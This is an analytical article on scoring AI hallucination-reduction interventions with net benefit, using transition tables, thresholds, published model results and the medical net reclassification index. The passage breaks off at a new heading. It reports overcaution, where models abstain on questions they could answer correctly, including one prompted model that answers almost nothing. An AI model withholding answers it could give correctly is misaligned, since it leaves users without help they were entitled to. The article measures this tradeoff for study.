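# Net benefit analysis for safety interventions that trade errors for unhelpfulness

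## Scoring wrong answers, correct answers and abstentions

Net benefit analysis is a method for judging a change that does some good and some harm. The analyst counts the gains and losses, converts the losses into units of gain, and subtracts them. Medical statisticians use it to judge diagnostic tests and risk models. It can also be applied to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models sometimes give fluent, confident answers that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers can try to reduce hallucinations with interventions, which are changes such as rewriting the model's instructions, putting a filter between the model and the user, training the model further, or steering it by altering its internal activations while it runs.

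Many interventions work partly by making the model decline more questions, usually including some it would have got right. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, trained an open model, LLaMA2-Chat-13B, to admit when it did not know something. On a set of trivia questions, their most honest version (by their own measure) declined 68% of the questions that neither it nor the original model could answer correctly. It also declined 16% of the questions that the original had answered correctly, and overall accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.9%. To decide whether to ship the new version, an evaluator must first decide how bad an error is, because the new version gives both fewer wrong answers and fewer useful ones.

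### Three outcomes and the transition table

A reply to a question with a known answer can be correct, wrong, or an abstention, which declines to answer ("I don't know"). Declining a request because the answer might do harm is a refusal, which is a separate matter. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, defined the three outcomes for SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. For example, a reply that names two footballers when only one of them scored the goal is incorrect. A reply is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it.

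The three categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, coded abstentions by a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, in two ways. A second language model classified each reply by its content, and a fixed rule checked the first sentence for an abstaining phrase. At one penalty for errors, the choice of coding alone changed the score by 0.273 points per question, where a correct answer earns one point. That is larger than many of the effects an evaluator hopes to detect, so the coding rule has to stay the same before and after the intervention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call the three-way split "deliberately simple" and would like evaluations to also handle tentative answers such as "I would guess".

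Once the outcomes are defined, the evaluator runs the same questions through the old and new versions and counts how many moved from each outcome to each other outcome. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends a table of correct and wrong answers before and after a change, instead of a single figure for wrong answers. Adding abstentions gives the nine-cell transition table that Yang and colleagues also drew. Here is one for an invented intervention tested on 1,000 questions.

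| Before | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 540 | 10 | 50 | 600 |
| Wrong | 30 | 150 | 120 | 300 |
| Abstained | 5 | 5 | 90 | 100 |
| Total after | 575 | 165 | 260 | 1,000 |

Wrong answers fell from 300 to 165, and correct answers fell from 600 to 575. The net loss of 25 correct answers reflects 60 questions that lost a correct answer and 35 that gained one. Most people would probably accept this trade, but we need to assign weights to wrong answers, correct answers and abstentions to explain why and to identify who should not accept it.

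### When answering beats abstaining

Consider a single question first. Let uC, uA and uW be the utilities (the values to whoever bears the consequences) of a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering has an expected utility of p × uC + (1 − p) × uW. Abstaining yields uA for certain. Answering is better when

p × uC + (1 − p) × uW > uA,

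which rearranges to

p > (uA − uW) / (uC − uW).

The fraction on the right is the threshold, t. Its numerator is how much worse a wrong answer is than silence, and its denominator is how much worse a wrong answer is than a correct one. If a correct answer is better than silence and silence is better than a wrong answer, t can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. OpenAI's published specification for the behaviour of its models ranks the three outcomes in this order, as Kalai and colleagues note, but does not specify how much better one is than another, so a developer who accepts the ranking could still defend a threshold of 5% or 95%.

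Adding the same constant to all three utilities leaves the fraction unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by the same positive number. The evaluator may therefore fix two of them freely. The convenient choice is to give a correct answer 1 and an abstention 0, so that a wrong answer gets −L. The penalty L is then the cost of one wrong answer in units of the benefit of one correct answer, and substitution gives

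t = (0 + L) / (1 + L) = L / (1 + L).

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The expected score is zero at 75%, which is therefore the confidence threshold t for this penalty. For any threshold t, the corresponding penalty for a wrong answer is L = t / (1 − t).

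| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold (t) | When to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Whenever there is any chance of being right |
| 1 | 0.5 | When more likely right than wrong |
| 3 | 0.75 | When more than 75% likely to be right |
| 9 | 0.9 | When more than 90% likely to be right |

Kalai and colleagues used these four penalties in their experiments. The row for L = 0 is ordinary accuracy, which most tests of language models report as their main score. Under this scoring, a wild guess never scores worse than an abstention, which Kalai and colleagues argue is one reason hallucinations persist.

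The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters, where a doubtful character could go to a human instead of being labelled. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the optimum rule for such rejections and showed how the error rate relates to the rejection rate. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restated the rule as rejecting whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

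Work on classifiers that can abstain usually uses costs instead of utilities, so the formula can look different. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the ratio as (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer). With costs as negative utilities, this ratio equals 1 − t, the highest probability of error at which the system should still answer. In the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error has a cost of 1, a rejection 0.2 and a correct label 0. So t is 0.8 and L is 4, and the system should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8.

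One practical objection to Chow's rule is that nobody knows p. Guan and colleagues press it, since estimates of the probability can be poor and the quality of the decisions depends on them. The rule asks for less than it seems to, though. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, a system that knows p is above 0.8 gains nothing by learning whether it is 0.88 or 0.96, because the decision is the same. And an evaluator comparing two versions of a model needs no estimate of p at all. The replies are already in, and all that remains is to score them with the same L. (A single L assumes that every wrong answer costs the same, which is often false.)

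Some papers put this score on other scales. Kalai and colleagues sometimes give 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − t, 0 and −t. Subtracting t from the first set of scores produces the second, and dividing the second by 1 − t produces the penalty scale of 1, 0 and −L. At any one threshold, all three scales rank policies identically. However, at t = 0.9, an improvement of 1 point per question on the penalty scale is only 0.1 on the other two. An average over several thresholds therefore gives strict thresholds much more weight on the penalty scale, so averages on different scales could rank two versions differently.

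### What each move is worth

The value of each move in the transition table is the score after the move minus the score before it. Turning a wrong answer into a correct one is worth 1 + L, because it removes a penalty of L and adds a benefit of 1. Turning a wrong answer into an abstention is worth L, and turning an abstention into a correct answer is worth 1. The reverse moves have the same values with a minus sign. Questions whose outcome doesn't change contribute nothing.

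| Move | Value of one move | Questions in the example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to correct | 1 + L | 30 | 30 + 30L |
| Wrong to abstained | L | 120 | 120L |
| Abstained to correct | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct to abstained | −1 | 50 | −50 |
| Correct to wrong | −(1 + L) | 10 | −10 − 10L |
| Abstained to wrong | −L | 5 | −5L |
| Total | | 220 | −25 + 135L |

Dividing by the number of questions gives the change in net benefit, (−25 + 135L) / 1000. With no penalty for errors, the intervention lowers net benefit by 0.025 per question. It raises net benefit by 0.11 at L = 1 and by 0.38 at L = 3. The two versions tie when 135L = 25, so the break-even penalty is 0.185 and the break-even threshold is 0.185 / 1.185, or 0.156. The new version is therefore better if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

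The break-even threshold is the net loss of correct answers divided by the net loss of answers. The old version answered 900 questions and the new one answers 740, so the new version gives 160 fewer answers and 25 fewer correct ones. The break-even threshold is therefore 25/160, or 15.6%. The intervention is a good idea exactly when the threshold for answering is higher than this, just as withholding a single answer is a good idea when its chance of being correct is below the threshold.

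The total, −25 + 135L, contains only two facts about the intervention: correct answers fell by 25 and wrong answers fell by 135. This holds generally. Net benefit is the share of correct answers minus L times the share of wrong ones, so

change in net benefit = (change in correct − L × change in wrong) / number of questions.

Net benefit depends on the total numbers of correct and wrong answers, not on how individual questions moved between categories. An intervention that turned 25 correct answers and 135 wrong answers into abstentions, and changed nothing else, would also end with 575 correct and 165 wrong. Its net benefit would equal the original's at every penalty, although it changed the outcomes of 160 questions and the original changed 220.

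Some summaries of the transition table give different scores to versions that produce the same numbers of correct and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues compute a prudence score, which is the share of abstentions by the new version among questions that neither version answers correctly. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of formerly correct questions on which the new version abstains. Their honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. The invented intervention has an honesty score of 74.6% and the quieter one 77.3%. The gap is legitimate for their purpose, which was to test whether a model recognises the limits of its own knowledge. It is awkward for someone deciding which version to ship, because users would get the same numbers of correct and wrong answers from either. The equal weighting of the two halves is also a harm weight of a sort, but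 nobody derived it from the harm an error causes.

The totals are enough to calculate the net benefit, and they are often all that a developer publishes. The full table is still useful because it helps an evaluator estimate how much of the change is due to chance. It also shows which questions changed, and this matters if some errors are worse than others.

Kalai and colleagues report such totals for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. On these questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. The same arithmetic applies even though these are separate models, not one model before and after an intervention. Going from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini lowers the share of correct answers by 4.6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 56. The break-even penalty is therefore 4.6 / 56,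 or about 0.08, which corresponds to a threshold of just under 8%. GPT-5-mini scores higher at any penalty above about 0.08, although o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone.

### Comparison with always abstaining

A new version can improve on a bad old version and still be worse than a system that answers nothing. Such a system gives no correct or wrong answers, so its net benefit is zero at every penalty. Any policy that scores below zero at a given penalty does more harm than good on the questions tested, and users would be better off if it answered none of them.

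The condition for scoring above zero is simple. Call the share of questions that the model answers its coverage, and let a be its accuracy on the questions it answers. Correct answers are then coverage × a of all questions, and wrong answers are coverage × (1 − a). Net benefit is

coverage × (a − L × (1 − a)) = coverage × (a − t) / (1 − t).

Coverage and 1 − t are both positive, so net benefit has the same sign as a − t. A policy beats always abstaining only if its accuracy on answered items, a, exceeds the threshold, t. Moon and Terven et al. both use this identity without dividing by 1 − t.

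In the invented example the old version was right on 600 of its 900 answers (66.7%) and the new version is right on 575 of 740 (77.7%). Their net benefits per question at the four penalties are:

| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Old version | New version | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.575 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.410 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.300 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.100 | −0.910 | 0 |

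At L = 3, the intervention turns a harmful system into a slightly useful one. At L = 9, it brings by far its largest improvement, 1.19 points per question, but the system still scores worse than one that never answers. Reporting only the change would make the intervention look best in the one setting of the four where nobody should deploy either version.

This happens with real systems too. Terven and colleagues took an open model, Qwen3-14B, and replaced a filter based on the model's own confidence with a separately trained component that decided which answers to release. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the replacement raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second question set, NQ-Open, the trained component again scored better than the filter, averaged over two thresholds, but still scored below always abstaining.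 GPT-5-mini is in a similar position on SimpleQA. Despite its advantage over o4-mini, its score falls below zero once the penalty for a wrong answer passes about 0.77, because it was right on 43.5% of the questions it answered.

Strict thresholds used to be out of reach on hard factual questions. When Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA in 2024, they observed that with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, a model would get a positive score only if it was right on at least 90% of the questions it attempted. The best of the eight models they tested was right on 47%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly on a newer benchmark, AA-Omniscience, with a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Even if that rate is a share of all questions, the least favorable reading, more than 91% of the model's answers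 were right. The two benchmarks use different questions, so these figures do not measure progress on one scale, but a threshold of 0.9 no longer rules out every model.

Accuracy on answered items determines whether the net benefit is positive or negative, and coverage strongly affects its size. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the bolder model. But at L = 3 its net benefit is only 0.048 per question, compared with 0.48 for the bolder model. The cautious model has the higher net benefit only when the threshold is above 0.894. At a threshold of 0.9, the bolder model's net benefit is zero, the same as abstaining on every question.

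## Reporting the changes separately, without a single score

Net benefit requires a value for L, which an evaluator may not have. The evaluator can instead report only how many wrong answers and how many correct answers the intervention removed, so that readers can decide for themselves whether the trade was a good one.

The best argument for reporting the changes separately is that wrong answers and unhelpful ones do such different kinds of harm. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts that encourage abstention, gives the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file for damages. If the answer gives too late a deadline, the person could lose the whole claim. If the answer is "I don't know", they might only have to make a phone call, or they might be badly harmed if the real deadline is close and they can't afford a lawyer. There is no agreed rate for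 converting one of these harms into the other, and any rate that suited this question would be absurd for a question about a footballer.

Combining the changes into a single score also hides who bears each harm. Users who lose correct answers are usually not the ones spared wrong answers, so the reduction in errors doesn't compensate them for their loss.

Some biostatisticians favor reporting the changes separately when evaluating medical risk models. Adding a new blood test to a model can improve predictions for people who will fall ill and worsen them for people who won't. Because these two changes have different consequences, these statisticians see little to gain from combining them into one figure, as the net reclassification index does. If they must use a single number, they prefer net benefit. OpenAI's specification for its models is consistent with this position, since it ranks the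 three outcomes without quantifying the differences between them.

### A filter that abstains when two answers disagree

Kalai and colleagues ran an experiment that shows what is at stake. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In the closed-rubric part of the experiment, the prompt contained the question and nothing about scoring. (In another part, the prompt also stated the scoring rule.)

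The intervention was a filter. The model answered the question twice, independently, then read the question and both answers and judged whether the answers were consistent. If they were, the filter released the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. Kalai and colleagues chose this filter because it is simple, and they note that more effective and more efficient methods exist.

Their results table gives the average scores at L = 0 and L = 1. Only the L = 1 score subtracts the share of wrong answers, so the difference between the two scores equals that share. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of wrong answers is 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28 without the filter and 0.61 − 0.52 = 0.09 with it. Questions answered neither correctly nor incorrectly are abstentions.

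| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after | Abstained before | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The published scores have two decimal places, so each share of wrong answers could be off by 0.01. Newer models have appeared since, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the figures are more useful as a worked example than as a guide to current systems.

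Whether the filter succeeded depends on the measure. It lowered accuracy on all four models, but it also removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. The reduction was smaller for Claude because it already abstained on a third of the questions. Grok 4 lost the most correct answers, 13 per 100 questions, and ended up abstaining on about half of the questions.

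This filter either releases the model's first answer or abstains, so it cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one or answer a question on which the model first abstained. The correct and wrong answers that disappeared must therefore have become abstentions, so the totals show nearly everything that changed. (The totals match the changes on individual questions only approximately, because the "before" figures average the model's two answers.) Most interventions can also change answers in other ways, so their totals are much less informative.

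### What the totals hide

The previous section compared an invented intervention on 1,000 questions with one that changes fewer answers but has the same totals, and so the same net benefit at every penalty. The second intervention works like the filter, and this is its transition table.

| Before | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 575 | 0 | 25 | 600 |
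| Wrong | 0 | 165 | 135 | 300 |
| Abstained | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total after | 575 | 165 | 260 | 1,000 |

The first intervention gave new wrong answers to 15 questions, ten of which the old version had answered correctly. It took a correct answer away from 60 questions and supplied one to 35 questions that had lacked it. The quieter intervention took a correct answer away from 25 questions and gave no new answers, right or wrong.

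The objection to totals is strong for upgrades, where people may already rely on the old version, but fairly weak for new products. A company that has built a product on the old version may have checked particular answers, and for that company the ten questions that went from correct to wrong are new faults in something that worked. For a new user, the chances of a correct answer and of a wrong one are the same under either intervention, so the totals are enough.

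In real interventions, a small net change in accuracy often hides larger changes in both directions. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, compared several ways of adding abstention to a model that answers questions about images. One of them, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, lowered accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions by only 0.37 percentage points, with 62 correct answers lost and 41 errors corrected. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a small model trained on medical questions changed its average accuracy on four other tasks by just 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of its answers went from correct to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to correct.

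Even adding meaningless text to a prompt can sharply lower accuracy on some questions while barely changing the average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put a long string of pseudo-words before test questions. Grok 4.20's average accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, with reasoning switched off, changed by 0.1 points. On the 10% of questions with the largest drops, accuracy fell by 21.4 points after correcting for chance variation.

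### Errors that became abstentions

Separate counts also show whether a model that gives fewer wrong answers is giving more correct ones or just answering fewer questions.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for any reply that did not contradict documents retrieved from the web, including "I don't know". On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions, leaving 18.0% correct, compared with about 20.4% before training. When made to answer every question, the model got 20.2% right before training and 20.6% after. Training had therefore taught it almost no new facts, but had made it much better at abstaining when it would otherwise have been wrong.

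A prompt can have a similar but blunter effect. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain, also on PopQA. The error rate among its answers fell from 53.3% to 22.0%, but its coverage fell from 97% to 29%. Multiplying by coverage gives the shares of all questions. Wrong answers fell from 51.7% to 6.4% and correct answers from 45.3% to 22.6%, so the prompt removed most of the errors but also half of the useful answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore says that accuracy on answered questions "must always be read together with coverage", and it reports correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions as separate shares of all questions.

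Steering can also make a model abstain more often. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) strengthened an internal feature of a small Gemma model that tends to be active when a name is unfamiliar. On 400 questions about people, films, cities and songs the model did not know, abstentions rose from 33% to 79%. The model stopped answering 197 of the questions and started answering 13 others. Since all the questions were about unfamiliar subjects, the result doesn't show how many correct answers the same steering would lose on familiar ones.

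Unlearning reverses the value of some changes. Developers use it to make a model forget selected material, such as hazardous biology, so on those questions a lost correct answer is a success. A standard net benefit score would count it as a loss unless the evaluator reversed the sign for those questions. The usual check is whether accuracy on multiple-choice questions has dropped to the level of random guessing. But Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found that unlearned models often invent an answer when they should admit that they don't know. Accuracy is equally low in either case, so evaluators can detect the invented answers only by counting wrong answers and abstentions separately. Their method, ReVa, further trains an unlearned model to admit when it doesn't know. On questions about the forgotten material, models trained with ReVa declined both at first and when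 asked again nearly twice as often as those trained with the next best method.

### When no weights are needed

Sometimes the separate counts are enough to show which version is better. One version dominates another if it gives at least as many correct answers and no more wrong ones, and does strictly better on at least one of the two. The dominating version cannot score lower, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. This conclusion relies only on the ranking in OpenAI's specification.

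*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests how well models can describe people, places and other entities. Two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave descriptions that matched the reference on 38.8% of questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, and both abstained on the rest. On this test, anyone who thinks an error is even slightly worse than silence should prefer Llama.

Even when one model dominates another in the totals, some people may be worse off with it, because two models with equal shares of correct answers may be right about different questions. Zhang's own method, ReFrain, which achieved a stronger result than dominance in the totals, estimates whether a question is answerable and replaces the model's answer with "none of the above" when the estimate falls below a cutoff. The developer sets the cutoff on separate calibration questions by choosing how many correct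 answers the method may replace. The evaluation included 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones, for which "none of the above" was the right reply.

| Setting | Correct answers lost | Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | n/a | 54.63% |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in calibration | 0 | 61.94% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed in calibration | 8 | 74.05% |
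| Same estimates with the default cutoff | 298 | 92.16% |

The strictest setting dominates the original model question by question because it loses no correct answers, but it misses much of the possible benefit. Allowing eight losses avoids errors on about 610 more unanswerable questions, and most people would surely accept that. The default cutoff avoids about 915 more but loses 290 further correct answers, a tradeoff on which people could reasonably disagree. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the filter lost some correct answers for all four models, so dominance can't settle the choice there either.

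### Every decision implies a weight

The main objection to reporting the counts alone is that somebody must still decide whether to ship the new version, and that decision implies a weight even if nobody states one. Suppose a developer picks the middle ReFrain setting from the table. Preferring it to the strictest setting implies that 610 avoided errors are worth more than eight correct answers, so L is above about 0.013. Preferring it to the default cutoff implies that 915 avoided errors are worth less than 290 correct answers, so L is below about 0.32. Zhang frames the problem as a budget for lost correct answers, but a budget also implies a weight.

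I think the objection is right about decisions, but it has less force against reports.

 

The person who measures an intervention is often not the person who decides whether to use it, and one set of measurements may serve a hospital, a search engine and a quiz app. What all of them can use is the ratio of errors avoided to correct answers lost. It contains no harm weight, and each reader can compare it with the rate they would accept. For the filter, the published scores give these ratios:

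| Model | Errors avoided per 100 questions | Correct answers lost per 100 questions | Ratio | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 7 | 4.3 | 3.8 to 5.0 |
| Grok 4 | 32 | 13 | 2.5 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.5 to 5.0 |

With GPT-5, the filter avoided about four errors for each correct answer lost. That is worthwhile for a reader who would give up one correct answer to avoid four errors, but not for one who would require avoiding ten. The break-even penalty for an error is 1 divided by this ratio, or about 0.23 for GPT-5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone who thinks an error does at least as much harm as a correct answer does good should therefore want the filter on all four models. Because of rounding, it is unclear whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 had the better ratio, but Gemini 3 Pro clearly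 had the worst.

The ratio of errors avoided to correct answers lost is a poor way to rank interventions because it ignores their size. An intervention that avoids 10 errors but loses 2 correct answers has a ratio of 5, while one that avoids 300 errors but loses 100 correct answers has a ratio of only 3. But if avoiding an error is worth as much as giving a correct answer, the first has a net benefit of 8 correct answers and the second has a net benefit of 200.

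A high ratio can also come from a model that has nearly stopped answering. When Zong and colleagues gave their "I don't know" prompt to Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it answered 0.2% of the questions. The prompt avoided about 2.2 errors per correct answer lost, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5 mini. Llama had been wrong about twice as often as it was right, so almost any method that stopped it from answering would have produced a similar ratio. Readers therefore need the numbers of correct and wrong answers alongside the ratio.

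## Adding up reclassifications without weights: the net reclassification index

An evaluator who wants a single number without having to say how bad an error is could add up the good and bad moves in the transition table. The net reclassification index (NRI), a popular statistic in medical research, does something like this. It has a built-in harm weight that nobody chose and that changes from one dataset to the next.

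### Why the index appeared

Doctors estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from facts such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and researchers keep proposing new blood tests and scans to add to the calculation. To test an addition, they usually compared the area under the curve (AUC) with and without it. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who will fall ill than to a random person who won't. Additions rarely changed the AUC much. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D’Agostino and colleagues, 2008) cites one study in which a set of biomarkers raised it only from 0.76 to 0.77. In another, it rose from 0.805 to 0.808, even though about 30% of the people in the study changed risk category.

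Counting the people who change category is an alternative, but a change isn't always an improvement. Pencina and colleagues imagine a new model that moves 100 people from the 10–20% risk category to the category above 20%, and 25 of them later fall ill. The model has improved the placement of only those 25 people, even though the group's 25% rate of illness fits the higher category. The other 75 should have stayed where they were.

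Pencina and colleagues therefore counted people who fell ill ("events") separately from people who didn't ("non-events"). A move to a higher risk category is right for an event and wrong for a non-event. Their index is the sum of two differences:

NRI = (share of events moving up − share of events moving down) + (share of non-events moving down − share of non-events moving up).

The first bracket is the event NRI and the second is the non-event NRI.

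They tried it on 3,264 people in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study, by adding HDL ("good") cholesterol to a risk model. Over ten years, 183 of these people had a first coronary event. The AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.774, which was not statistically significant. With risk categories of under 6%, 6–20% and over 20%, the new model moved 29 people who had events to a higher category and 7 to a lower one, a net gain of 22 out of 183, or 0.120. Among the 3,081 people without events, 174 moved down and 173 moved up, a net gain of almost zero. The total index was 0.121, which was highly significant. Doctors already included HDL cholesterol in such models, so the index, unlike the AUC, was consistent with established practice.

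The net reclassification index became popular with researchers looking for biomarkers because it could show improvements where the AUC showed none. *Net Reclassification Index* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2013) reports that the index had more than 1,200 citations by June 2013. Part of the appeal was legitimate. A better risk estimate helps a patient only if it changes the treatment, and a change of category is closer to a change of treatment than a change in AUC is. The AUC also covers every possible cutoff, including many that no doctor would use.

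Pencina and colleagues made fairly modest claims for the index. They wanted the AUC to remain the first criterion, warned that the result depended on a "somewhat arbitrary choice of categories", and suggested that its two halves might need different weights. Many users were less careful. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* found that most of the studies it covered drew strong conclusions from the index, often without reporting the figures for events and non-events separately.

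### One table, three verdicts

Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, give an example in which the separate figures matter a great deal. Their data covered 5,878 people, 209 of whom developed coronary heart disease. The old model used standard risk factors, and the new one added a score for calcium in the coronary arteries. Suppose that a predicted five-year risk above 10% counts as high. Their reclassification table then gives these numbers of high-risk people:

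| | Events (209 people) | Non-events (5,669 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk under the old model | 37 | 248 |
| High risk under the new model | 77 | 404 |
| Change | +40 | +156 |

The new model flagged 40 more people who went on to fall ill and 156 more who didn't. The event NRI is 40/209, or +0.191, and the non-event NRI is −156/5,669, or −0.027. Their sum, the NRI, is +0.164, which is higher than the NRI for HDL cholesterol and looks like a clear success.

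However, only 3.6% of the people in the study fell ill. Kerr and colleagues also calculated a version of the index that weights each half by its share of the population, which gives (40 − 156)/5,878, or −0.020. By this measure, the calcium score made the classification worse.

Net benefit gives a third answer. In medicine it is the share of people correctly flagged minus t/(1 − t) times the share wrongly flagged, where t is the risk above which treatment is worthwhile. This is the first section's formula with "treat" in place of "answer", and t/(1 − t) is again the penalty L. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, describe it as an exchange rate that depends on clinical judgment. A doctor who treats patients at a risk of 10% will accept nine unnecessary treatments to reach one person who would have fallen ill, so the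 penalty for an unnecessary treatment is one ninth of the benefit of a necessary one. The change in net benefit is (40 − 156/9)/5,878, or about +0.004. That is equivalent to about four extra necessary treatments per 1,000 people, before subtracting the cost and inconvenience of the scans.

All three results come from the same two numbers, 40 and 156. They differ in sign and size because they assume different exchange rates.

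| Measure | Wrongly flagged people who cancel out one correctly flagged person | Result | Verdict on the calcium score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted NRI | 1 | −0.020 | Harmful |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 9 | +0.004 | Slightly useful |
| NRI | 27 | +0.164 | Very useful |

The NRI is also easy to misread as a percentage of patients. It adds fractions that have different denominators, so it isn't a proportion, and its maximum is 2. The new model moved 142 people (2.4%) to the right side of the cutoff and 258 people (4.4%) to the wrong side, so its index of 0.164 doesn't mean that it classified 16.4% of people better.

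### The hidden weight

The figure of 27 in the table is the number of non-events divided by the number of events, 5,669/209. To see why, let r be the event rate (the share of people who fall ill), e the event NRI and n the non-event NRI. With two risk categories, the new model correctly flags an extra r × e of the whole population and wrongly flags (1 − r) × n fewer. So

change in net benefit = r × e + (1 − r) × n × t / (1 − t).

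If t happens to equal r, the two factors of 1 − r cancel and the right-hand side becomes r × e + r × n. This is r times the NRI. Therefore

NRI = (change in net benefit at a threshold equal to the event rate) / (event rate).

A two-category NRI is thus a net benefit with the event rate as the threshold. In the calcium example, this contradicts the 10% cutoff, which makes sense for a doctor who would accept nine unnecessary treatments for one necessary one. The index scores that doctor's decisions as if 27 unnecessary treatments were acceptable.

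Leening and Pencina (2018) argue in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index* that the index gives events more weight when they are rarer, because each half is a share of its own group. They were answering the common complaint that the index ignores how rare the disease is, and they think the extra weight is usually right for a serious disease. They criticize a rival version that gives events and non-events equal weight. In preventive cardiology, they point out, equal weights would favor leaving nine people with preventable heart disease untreated so that ten others could avoid unnecessary treatment.

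Leening and Pencina are right about equal weights and about the event rate affecting the index. But the event rate is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake does. If a disease became half as common, the weight on each case would roughly double, although missing a case would be no worse. Their example of a sensible weight, 12.3 to 1, comes from the 7.5% treatment threshold in American cholesterol guidelines, not from an event rate.

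They recommend that researchers report the two halves separately and then weight them to suit the situation. They would keep the simple sum for cases where no meaningful risk threshold exists, with the cutoff set at the event rate. The index works best in these cases because the cutoff matches its implicit weight.

When they disagree, the index can also make a change look worse than it is. Van Calster, Vickers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of markers and risk prediction models*, studied 1,938 women with suspected ovarian cancer, 28% of whom had it. Adding the tumor marker CA-125 to the model gave a negative NRI but improved all three measures that accounted for the consequences of mistakes.

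### Three categories, or none at all

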